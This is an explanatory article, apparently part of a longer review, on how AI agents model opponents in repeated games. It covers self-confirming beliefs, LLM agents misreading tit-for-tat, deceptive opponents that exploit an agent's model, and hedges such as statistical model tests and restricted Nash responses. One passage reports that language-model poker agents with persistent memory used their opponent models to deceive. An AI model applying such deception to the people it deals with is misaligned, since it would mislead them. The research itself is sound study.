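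Accidental errors can also reveal how players' strategies handle unusual situations, by briefly creating those situations. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers a player who learns by watching others whose moves occasionally go wrong. If errors occur at a rate ε, the learner needs many more than 1/ε observations to be sure of the best response, which means many more than 100 rounds at an error rate of 1%. With far fewer, candidates that began with equal probabilities keep roughly equal probabilities.

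Hidden information can also make different strategies look the same. Ganzfried and Sun use a small poker game in which the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability, the agent always holds a queen, and the opponent bets $10 or $1. Suppose the agent sees only the bets, and half of them are big. The opponent may be betting big with every king or with every jack. If it is every king, the agent should fold to a big bet and lose $1, because calling would lose $11. If it is every jack, calling wins $11. Big bets are equally frequent in both cases, so seeing more bets won't help the agent tell which strategy it faces.

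*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods for these games do not guarantee that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes and the number of rounds is unlimited. Ganzfried's algorithm provides this guarantee, but only if the observations are informative enough.

The developer can test for this failure by comparing the probabilities that the rival models gave to each of the opponent's moves. If the models gave a move equal probability, that round did not help distinguish them, and their weights should not have changed. An agent whose confidence in "always defects" rises from 50% to 90% over such rounds is wrongly treating repeated moves as evidence for that model.

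### Beliefs that protect themselves

One cooperative move would distinguish tit-for-tat from the other two strategies in the table. But an agent that has concluded its opponent always defects has no reason to make that move, because cooperating with such an opponent only loses points. So the agent defects, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the agent sees nothing that contradicts its belief.

Economists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody moved differently, but nobody does, so no player ever sees anything that contradicts them. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas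 critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such beliefs "superstitions". Players may never escape a bad equilibrium that rests on a superstition unless they experiment enough to produce evidence against that belief.

The Press/Hold game shows this if it is changed so that the opponent sees the agent's choice before replying. If the opponent would give in to 90% of demands but the agent believes it would give in to 30%, the agent will hold every time and earn 1 point a round, when Press would average 2.6. All of the agent's forecasts about Press are void because it never presses.

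An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing the figure is 90% when it is really 30%, will press and usually meet resistance. Each refusal loses it 10 points, but is seven times as likely under the 30% model as under the 90% model, so a few refusals are enough to change its mind. In this game, then, only cautious errors persist, and an agent that has avoided every loss may have the worst model.

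In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) studies players who suspect that all of their models may be wrong, and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer combinations of actions that can persist in this way. For example, an agent that learns only its own payoff can keep more false beliefs than one that also sees the opponent's move.

Learning from play does not remove the problem. Kang builds on a classic result about players whose initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they do not rule out what the opponent will do. If such players update their beliefs correctly, their predictions become accurate, but only about the course that play actually takes. If nobody cooperates, for example, a player never sees how a tit-for-tat opponent would have responded to a cooperative move.

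#### The right model and the wrong horizon

An agent can make the same mistake with a correct model if it looks only one round ahead. Liu and colleagues give an example with Hypothetical Minds, running on GPT-4o. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 6 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, and the cooperator gets nothing.

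The tit-for-tat opponent opens by cooperating. Hypothetical Minds defects and collects 10 points. Tit-for-tat then copies the defection, and both players keep defecting for 2 points a round. Constant defection earns Hypothetical Minds 28 points over the match. Constant cooperation would have earned it 54, even though this version of tit-for-tat always defects in the last round.

Better forecasts would not have helped, because defection earns more in the current round whatever the opponent does. The hypothesis "it copies my last move" also implies that cooperating now will bring cooperation next round, but an agent that uses the hypothesis only to predict one move misses that implication. In Kang's analysis, too, agents that predict the next move and respond to it can be expected to settle into an equilibrium of the single round, but not to sustain cooperation that depends on later payoffs.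 Simulations of Qwen 3.5-27B playing itself in five repeated games agreed with this.

Reflective Hypothetical Mind adds two steps to the original agent. After each round, it reviews what it could have done better and then revises its rules for choosing moves. In Liu and colleagues' example, it deliberately cooperated with tit-for-tat, and stable cooperation followed.

The paper's regret formula does not explain the improvement. It measures regret as the payoff the agent missed, assuming that the opponent's move would have been the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives defection zero regret and cooperation 2 or 4 points, so the formula on its own would push the agent towards defecting. The language model's written reflections are a more likely cause of the improvement. The results are averages over only five runs, and GPT-4o with no added components scored higher than Reflective Hypothetical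 Mind against three of the six opponents, including the grim one. The paper's theorem that the method converges to the right response assumes that the opponent's strategy is stationary and that the true model is among the hypotheses.

A self-confirming belief is recognisable in the record because the agent keeps taking the same action, its forecasts for that action score well, and nearly all its forecasts for the alternative are void. If the agent looks only one round ahead, its actions will also match its forecasts perfectly, so a test for a belief-action gap will not detect the problem.

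### A reasoning model that talks itself out of tit-for-tat

A study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert with co-authors Das and Dube, shows how these failures can combine. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked it a multiple-choice question about which type of opponent it was facing. They read the probabilities of the five answers and of its possible next actions from the model's output.

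| Opponent | Identified correctly before reasoning | Identified correctly after reasoning | Probability of the best action before | Probability of the best action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning improved the language model's choice of action against every opponent except tit-for-tat, against which it halved the probability of the best action. Nearly half of the tit-for-tat rounds ended with the wrong opponent model. As the games went on, the language model's output showed confusion progressively less often, whether or not the inferred opponent model was right.

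In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that the language model ended with the wrong hypothesis about the other agent, the right one had appeared earlier in the same chain of reasoning. In one tenth-round example, the model was almost certain of tit-for-tat from about sentence 50 to sentence 67, then reconsidered its own defection in round 3 and had abandoned the idea by sentence 75. The 94.6% figure is somewhat less surprising because the model's belief swung widely among five options in these rounds, so it would often pass through the correct one. Still, the model had considered the right hypothesis and did not keep it as an alternative.

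Das and Dube call this premature commitment, a term that describes a whole game better than a single round. In the median round against tit-for-tat, the belief did not settle until 88% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 29% against the opponent that always defected.

Each new prompt left out the model's earlier reasoning, so the wrong belief could carry over from one round to the next only through the moves that belief had led to. The figures fit this explanation. From the first ten rounds to the last ten, the average probability the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the model's own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The researchers did not test the explanation directly, for example by making the model cooperate for a few rounds. They also studied only one medium-sized model, against opponents that never learn.

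The high score against the grim opponent is misleading. Once that opponent starts defecting, defecting back is the best action, and the model gets credit for it in every later round. But the opponent started because the model had defected first, which reduced the available payoff from 3 points a round to 1. Judging each action against the history so far leaves out the harm the agent did by creating that history.

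### Opponents that react or deceive

So far, the opponent has followed a fixed rule. Ganzfried and Sun point out that a real opponent may change its play while the agent is still responding to how it played before. A poker player might start out very cautious, then turn aggressive after realising that the agent has begun to exploit this caution. The early caution need not be planned, because a run of bad cards can make anyone look cautious.

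Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study opponents that plan to deceive. Their example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. In their model, the deceived agent counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to the totals, as in fictitious play.

In one of their games, the opponent plays left or right, and the agent wins a point from the opponent by choosing the same side and loses one by choosing the other. The agent can also sit out, which is worth almost nothing to either player. The opponent alternates, starting with right. Whenever the opponent has played right more often than left, the agent chooses right, just as the opponent switches to left. Whenever the counts are level, the agent sits out. The opponent therefore wins a point every second round, although it could not win anything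 on average by announcing a fixed random mix and sticking to it.

The opponent's moves alternate predictably, so an agent that noticed the pattern would win every round. This agent loses because its model of the opponent is wrong and the opponent knows what that model is.

Ahmadi and colleagues define the *deception bonus* as the opponent's extra profit compared with what it would earn from the best fixed mix of actions it could announce in advance. The bonus can be arbitrarily large, but it is zero in some games, such as those where one of the agent's actions is best whatever the opponent does, because a false belief then doesn't change what the agent does. In games with random payoffs, the average bonus was much larger when one side's gain was the other's loss than when both could gain. It also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent keeps losing for as long as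 it keeps counting. Finding the most profitable deception is computationally hard in general, but they give exact methods for games with few actions, which include most of the games in this field.

A more elaborate model can also be deceived, as *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows with simulated players. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two want to keep as much as they can above a minimum amount, which differs between them. The receiver should refuse low offers from a selfish sender to push the next offer up, but accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing achieves nothing.

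The deceptive sender exploits this in two steps:

1. It opens with a fairly high offer. A selfish sender would almost never do this, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random.
2. It then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so no single low offer counts strongly against that model, and the receiver keeps accepting.

The receiver held the wrong belief throughout the game, and the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

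The receiver updated its beliefs correctly, but it only compared the three types with one another. It would have detected the trick if it had also checked whether "random", by itself, fitted the offers. If offers come in steps of 10% and all eleven offers after the first are 20% or less, a random sender would produce that run less than once in a million games.

Language models may behave like this sender. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents played long sessions of Texas Hold'em poker. Those with persistent memory built detailed models of their opponents, and only those agents used such models to deceive.

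A deceptive opponent can exploit a fixed rule for trusting a hypothesis. Suppose an agent in the Press/Hold game presses only while the hypothesis "it yields" is above the validation threshold of Hypothetical Minds, and holds otherwise. After the first few rounds, an opponent can yield three times, which raises the hypothesis back above the threshold, and then resist the Press that follows. The agent earns 1 point in each of three rounds and loses 10 in the fourth, an average of −1.75 per round. The opponent yields 75% of the time overall, so an agent that only counted the opponent's moves would have forecast about a 75% chance of yielding and held.

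An opponent may be reacting to the agent or deceiving it if the opponent's behavior changes when the agent's does. Forecasts that scored well while the agent was only watching start to fail once it acts on them, and the failures cluster in the rounds where it took a risk. Alon and colleagues use a related sign, a lasting gap between the reward the agent expects and the reward it gets. Neither sign proves intent, because an opponent that is merely learning would produce the same pattern.

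### When one model is enough

Using a single model takes less computation than keeping several, because each extra hypothesis needs its own predictions. It is also easier to read, since a person can check "it copies my last move" against a game log much more easily than a table of shifting weights. For many opponents, keeping rival hypotheses would make no difference.

This is true when there is plenty of evidence and the models make different predictions. Suppose the opponent in the three-model example yields in nine of the next ten rounds. The weight of "soft" rises from 50% to 99.7%, and the weighted forecast is 94.8%, compared with 95% from "soft" alone. Similarly, when opponents in Liu and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests always made the same move, the original Hypothetical Minds did about as well as the version with reflection and revised rules.

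Acting on the wrong model also does no harm when the same action is the best response to every plausible model. Das and Dube's random opponent is an example, because failing to identify it did the language model little harm. Defection is the best response to a random opponent, to one that always defects, to one that always cooperates and to a grim-trigger opponent that has already started defecting. An agent that mistakes one of these for another loses nothing as long as it keeps defecting.

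Small errors in the model are cheap as well. Ganzfried and Sun compare the payoff that the agent expects under its model with the payoff that the same strategy earns against the real opponent. Let M be the largest payoff, ignoring its sign, and N the number of actions. If the model's probability for every opponent action is off by less than δ, the two payoffs differ by less than:

M × N × δ

In the Press/Hold game, M is 10 and N is 2, so an error of under 2 percentage points changes the expected payoff by less than 0.4. Applying the same limit to the action that would really have been best shows that the agent gives up less than twice that amount by choosing the wrong one. (The exact figure for this game, 0.28 points, is lower still.)

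The argument applies to a model that is slightly wrong, but choosing the wrong model from a list is usually a much larger error. "Soft" and "firm" differ by 55 percentage points. For a gap that large, the formula only limits the difference to 11 points a round, and the agent can never lose more than 10 in a round anyway.

The argument also requires the model to be nearly right about the opponent's whole strategy, including how the opponent would reply to moves the agent has not made. Perfect predictions during mutual defection are therefore not enough to apply the argument.

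The guarantee also weakens quickly in longer games. In a single round, N is the number of moves open to the opponent, but over a match it is the number of complete plans for replying to whatever the agent might do. If each side has two actions, there are 8 such plans for two rounds, 128 for three, and 2 to the power of 1,023 for ten. M grows too, because it is now the payoff of the whole match. For a ten-round negotiation with an opponent that reacts to the agent's moves, the permitted error is so small that no model inferred from play could be accurate enough.

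## Ways to act when the model may be wrong

An agent can guard against a wrong model at several points in a match. It can keep rival models when it makes a forecast, test the model it relies on, make a move that helps it distinguish between the rival models, and limit what it would lose if the model were wrong. Each of these measures takes computing time, delays the agent, gives up points to test the models, or forgoes profit that a bolder agent would have made.

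### Responding to every model or to one drawn at random

The easiest protection is to respond to the weighted forecast of all the models. In the three-model Press/Hold example, this led the agent to choose Hold instead of a losing Press. In a single round, it takes one prediction per model and a short calculation. Over a long match, it takes a lot of computation because the agent has to plan against all the models at once and allow for how their weights will change as it learns.

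PS-BR avoids most of that work by drawing one model of the opponent at random, by weight. Kang argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that this suits language models. When a language model names the opponent's strategy at its default randomness setting, Kang treats the answer as a draw from the language model's beliefs, so nobody has to write the weights down.

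Kang also proves a limit on what sampling costs. If the weights of the models are w₁, w₂ and so on, two independent draws name different models with probability:

D = 1 − Σ wₖ²

If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, sampling earns at most D less than the best response to the weighted forecast, judged by the agent's own beliefs. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, D is 0.62. The Press/Hold payoffs span 14 points, so the proof guarantees a loss of at most 8.7 points a round, but the actual loss is about 0.9 points. With weights of 95%, 3% and 2%, D would be 0.10 and the actual loss about 0.09 points.

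Sampling therefore does little harm once the agent is nearly sure. Kang proves that the agent will become nearly sure if the true strategy is on its list, every model gives every action at least some small probability, and the wrong models keep making different predictions from the true one in the situations that arise. Tit-for-tat and grim fail the last condition because they make the same predictions during mutual defection, so the weights never settle on one of them. Sampling can then help by accident. An agent that draws tit-for-tat in one round out of five will sometimes cooperate and see the reply, while an agent that responds to the weighted forecast one round at a time will always defect.

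No agent in Kang's experiments responded to the weighted forecast, so the experiments don't show which method is better. They compared PS-BR with the simpler method of naming the opponent's next move and responding to it. In one test on the five repeated games, a prompt told both copies of Qwen 3.5-27B to expect a particular cooperative strategy from each other. In rounds 161 to 180 of 200, the PS-BR agents followed the cooperative pattern at least 92.5% of the time in every game. The agents that named a single move followed it every time in the prisoner's dilemma and never in the other four games. The whole difference could be due to planning, because PS-BR also simulated 20 rounds ahead while the simpler method considered only the current round.

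*Bayes' Bluff* (2012), an older poker study, tested responding to the weighted set of models, to the most likely model and to a sampled one. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, responding to the most likely model performed much like sampling. For full Texas hold'em, the researchers used only sampling and had not implemented the weighted response.

An agent making a single decision with known payoffs has little reason to sample, because the weighted response is at least as good according to the agent's own beliefs and takes almost no extra work.

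### Rejecting a model that has no better rival

Suppose the agent's model gives the opponent a 95% chance of yielding in each round, and the opponent resists in three of ten rounds. If the model were right, the opponent would resist in three or more of ten rounds only about 1% of the time. That is a good reason to stop relying on the model, even if the agent has nothing better.

The weights may not reveal the problem. Suppose the only rival model gives a 30% chance of yielding, and both models started with equal weight. Seven or more yields in ten are just as unlikely under the rival, at about 1%, so the 95% model ends up with 54% of the weight and the rival with 46%. If the opponent then yields three more times, the weight of the 95% model rises to 97% and the forecast to 93%, and the agent presses. An opponent that really yields 70% of the time could easily produce this record, and pressing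 against it loses points.

Nor can the agent wait for a flat contradiction. As *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out, no move strictly rules out a model that gave every observed move some probability. The agent needs a statistical test, and the test has to cope with predictions that change from round to round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, describe one that works roughly like this:

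1. The agent saves the probabilities that the model gave before each of the opponent's moves.
2. It scores the real moves against them. One possible score divides the probability of the move the opponent made by the probability of the move the model thought likeliest, then averages over all rounds.
3. It generates imaginary histories, 50 in most of the experiments, by drawing moves from the model's own probabilities, and scores them in the same way.
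4. It rejects the model if the real score would be rare among the imaginary ones, with a threshold of 1%.

The test needs no rival model. It was almost always right with most choices of score when opponents ignored the agent's moves. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds. The test did badly when the score compared only overall move frequencies, because these opponents all used each move about equally often in the long run.

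Models of opponents that reacted to the agent were harder to test. Across 78 two-action games, the test usually kept correct models but rejected wrong ones inconsistently. The agent often never reached the situations where the model and the opponent differed, so the history contained no evidence against the model.

An agent that rejects its model can look for another model or use a safe default action. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which in the Press/Hold game is Hold.

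If a language-model agent writes a hypothesis after round 10 to explain the first ten rounds, it should start testing the hypothesis at round 11, because the hypothesis will fit the earlier rounds whether or not it is right. If the opponent may have changed its strategy, the agent can also limit the test to recent moves, as some of the programs that Albrecht and Stone describe do.

### Checking after every round

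An agent that tests its model once, with a 5% threshold, will wrongly reject a correct model at most 5% of the time. If it tests after every round, each test is another chance of a false alarm. For example, a model might correctly give the other agent a 95% chance of yielding each round. If the agent rejects the model whenever the model gives a probability of 5% or less to at least as many refusals as have occurred so far, it will reject this correct model about 12% of the time over 28 rounds, and is certain to do so over a long enough match.

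An agent that checks its model continually needs a test whose error rate doesn't depend on how often it checks or when it stops. One such test keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Before each round, the agent records a second forecast, for example one based on how often the opponent has made each move so far. After the move, it multiplies the ratio by the probability the second forecast gave to that move, divided by the probability the model gave. If the model is right, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however poor the second forecast is. A poor second forecast will, however, take longer to detect a bad model.

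Suppose the second forecast is always a 70% chance of yielding. Each time the opponent yields, the ratio changes by a factor of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.30/0.05, or 6. If the opponent refuses in rounds 4, 7 and 10, the ratio after ten rounds is about 25, which isn't enough to reject the model at the 1% level. A refusal in round 11 would raise it to about 153, which is enough. With continual checking, the agent therefore needs one more refusal here before it can reject the model, and in the Press/Hold game it could lose another 10 points as a result.

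Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test compares every result with the same 1% threshold. Their accuracy figures measure the share of time steps with the right decision, so a brief false alarm hardly affects them. An agent that permanently discards a model after its first rejection would lose more correct models than one would expect from those figures.

### Paying for evidence with a probing move

When competing models agree on everything the agent has seen, the agent can work out in advance whether the benefit of a move that would tell them apart outweighs the loss from making it.

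Suppose an agent and its opponent are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both have been defecting, and 20 rounds remain. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and an 80% chance that it always defects. If the agent keeps defecting, it will earn 20 points against either type of opponent.

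Suppose it cooperates twice instead. If the opponent always defects, the agent earns 0 instead of 1 in both rounds, then goes back to defecting, so the probe costs 2 points. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the agent earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 19, for a total of 57, which is a gain of 37. On average, the probe is worth:

0.2 × 37 − 0.8 × 2 = +5.8 points

A shorter probe is slightly better. The agent cooperates once, then defects in the next round while it waits to see the reply. It loses only 1 point against an opponent that always defects. Against tit-for-tat, having to repair the damage from its second defection limits its gain to 36 points. Its average gain is 6.4 points. The longer probe does better against an opponent that resumes cooperation only after two cooperative moves.

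The 20% doesn't have to be accurate, which helps because the probabilities a language model assigns are often unreliable. Cooperating twice is worthwhile as long as the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 5%. At 20%, it is worthwhile with six or more rounds left. But an agent that has dropped tit-for-tat from its list has in effect set the chance to zero, so it will never probe.

Probing can also lose more than it gains. In the version of the Press/Hold game where the opponent sees the demand before it replies, an agent might give a 20% chance to a model in which the opponent yields to 90% of demands, and an 80% chance to one in which it yields to 30%. One success would raise the forecast chance of yielding to only 56%, and the agent would need three successes in a row before Press became the better choice. With 20 rounds left, the agent can expect to lose more by probing than it would gain,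 so it should hold.

A probe also needs a stopping rule. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested a Leduc hold'em program that probed suspected weaknesses in 10% of hands and switched to a full best response once its winnings confirmed them. It lost money overall against three of 24 opponents because it kept losing money on probes without ever gathering enough evidence to switch.

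Acting at random is a crude alternative. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent did this, their test detected many more wrong models, but it still missed many whose predictions differed only slightly from the opponent's behaviour.

### Hedging against the best counter

The agent has to act before it has finished testing and probing. It can choose a strategy that does well if the model is right and loses little if the model is wrong. The usual measure of this possible loss is *exploitability*. It is how far a strategy's payoff falls below the value of the game (what equilibrium play guarantees) when the opponent knows the strategy and plays the best counter to it.

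The simplest hedge is to toss a weighted coin before each game and play either the best response or the equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors shows how to do better. Let a win score 1 and a loss −1, and suppose the model is that the opponent always plays rock:

| Strategy | Average if the model is right | Average against the best counter |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
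| Coin toss: "always paper" with probability 2/3, otherwise an even mix | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Paper 2/3 of the time, rock 1/3 | +0.67 | −0.33 |

The last strategy earns as much against rock as the coin toss does, and is half as exploitable. It adds only rock, which ties with the expected move and beats scissors, the move a hostile opponent would play against paper.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general method for finding such hedges, called the *restricted Nash response*. The method changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a chance event that picks one of two copies of the game, with only the opponent knowing which. The agent plays its equilibrium strategy for the changed game, which is ordinary equilibrium play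 when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. In the example above, p = 0.5 produces the last row of the table.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em. The table shows three strategies, two of them built to beat a weak program called A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

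| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against eight programs | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response lost almost 750, the amount a player loses by folding every hand, against one of the programs it wasn't built for. The restricted response gave up nearly three-quarters of the profit from A60 but still did better overall than equilibrium play.

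Ganzfried and Sun think the method is too cautious because it assumes that the opponent, when free, plays a perfect counter to the agent's strategy. They argue that an agent that is fairly confident in its model should instead guard against small departures from that model.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

The restricted Nash response uses the same p in every situation, although an agent usually knows some parts of its opponent's strategy much better than others. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that when they built the model from fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. This was partly because the model assumed the opponent would call in any situation where it had not been seen to act.

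Their *data-biased response* sets p separately for each decision point, according to n, the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act there. One version uses:

p = pₘₐₓ × n / (n + 1)

With no observations, p is zero and the agent plans for a worst-case opponent. p reaches half its maximum, pₘₐₓ, after one observation and 90% of it after nine. In another version, p rises linearly and reaches pₘₐₓ at ten observations. Even with only 100 games to learn from, the linear version did slightly better than equilibrium play and was hardly more exploitable, as long as pₘₐₓ was below 1.

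The same rule would help an agent that has seen 40 of its opponent's moves after a Hold but only one after a Press. The straight-line version would set the agent's trust in its model to pₘₐₓ after a Hold and to a tenth of pₘₐₓ after a Press.

### Auditing a strategy before playing it

A carefully built response can still be more exploitable than the agent intended. Li and Huang therefore measure the exploitability of each new strategy before the agent plays it. Their method for poker and similar games starts from equilibrium play and repeats five steps during a match:

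1. **Detect.** The agent groups similar decisions, such as all those where the opponent holds a weak hand and faces a raise, and counts the opponent's actions in each group. It puts an interval around each frequency that stays valid however often the agent checks. It flags a weakness only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the chance of any false flag in the match is at most 5%.
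2. **Model conservatively.** The agent assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If the equilibrium is to fold 30% of the time and the interval runs from 45% to 75%, the model adds 15 points to the opponent's folding. Where the agent has flagged nothing, it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Solve.** It computes a restricted response to this model at one of seven levels of p, from 0 to 0.9.
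4. **Certify.** It calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from the complete new strategy. This calculation does not use the opponent model.
5. **Deploy.** If the result is within a budget set in advance, the agent plays the strategy unchanged until the next check. Otherwise, it discards the strategy and uses a lower p.

A mistake in the model can therefore cost the agent profit, but it cannot push the expected loss beyond the budget. Li and Huang ran the method for 800 hands against each of 24 artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em, ten times each, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand:

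| Method | Gain over equilibrium, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between the best response to the model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Probe, then switch to a full best response | 0.034 | Not certified |

The coin toss used the same method of modelling the opponent and earned about the same, but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. When a model is close to equilibrium, many actions are almost equally good against it, but a best response still picks one of them every time, which a hostile opponent can exploit.

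Low values of p can still earn much of the profit. Against one opponent that called too often, and whose true strategy was known, playing with p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain and was only 6% as exploitable. By contrast, a program that immediately played an unrestricted best response to its cautious model lost 0.66 chips a hand to one opponent.

Li and Huang also tested a deceptive opponent that showed a weakness until the agent began exploiting it, then switched to the best counter. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget. In 36,000 hands against hostile opponents in three games, no expected loss exceeded the certified amount by more than a small rounding tolerance.

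The drawback of the method is that it misses profit. In Leduc hold'em, it earned only 18% of what was available and profited reliably from 13 of the 24 opponents. Small weaknesses spread over many decisions take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs around 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but it got at most 155 for any group of decisions in 800 hands. Of 12 opponents with such weaknesses, the method acted against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it earned nothing from three opponents with blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

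The guarantee covers expected losses, so an unlucky agent can still lose more. It also requires a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the game must be small enough for a program to search completely. For larger games, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) computes a restricted response while looking only a limited number of moves ahead. This response also clearly beat the coin-toss mixture.

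### Open-ended negotiation and teamwork

In most negotiations, the agent doesn't know the other side's payoffs and nobody can list every possible message, so the agent can't start from an equilibrium or calculate exploitability exactly. But it can still check an action's worst case. In the original Press/Hold game, a refused Press scores 11 points less than Hold would have, and a successful one scores 3 more. Suppose the developer allows a shortfall of at most 22 points over the match. Before each Press, ordinary code checks that a refusal would not push the total shortfall past that limit. If the first two Presses are refused, the agent plays Hold for the rest of the match, however confident its forecast is.

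This limit works against any opponent, even a deceptive one, as long as Hold keeps its value. It fails if refusing a demand makes later rounds worse, for example because the other side walks out. The developer would then have to include the value of the remaining deal in the possible loss.

In teamwork, preparing for the worst makes less sense, because a partner who departs from the model's predictions is unlikely to be trying to do harm. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests a version of the restricted response for games with several players or shared interests. In this version, each of the other players follows the agent's model of them with some probability, and otherwise does what is best for themselves. The agent therefore has to know what the others want, which it is often still trying to infer.

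Kang's agents were language models, but the experiments on rejecting models, restricted responses and certified strategies used action counts or strategies written as programs. It is unclear how well these methods work with forecasts that a language model states in words. A stated 70% comes with no number of observations, which the data-biased formula needs as its n. A developer can supply n by counting how often the agent has seen the opponent act in a similar situation, but this requires deciding which situations count as similar.

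Overconfident forecasts would also distort the weighted response and the value of a probe, because both calculations use the agent's probabilities without correcting them. A limit on losses doesn't depend on those probabilities. Li and Huang list language-model agents among the poker opponents they would like to exploit next. Full-scale poker is too large for their exact check, so they would first need a reliable approximation.
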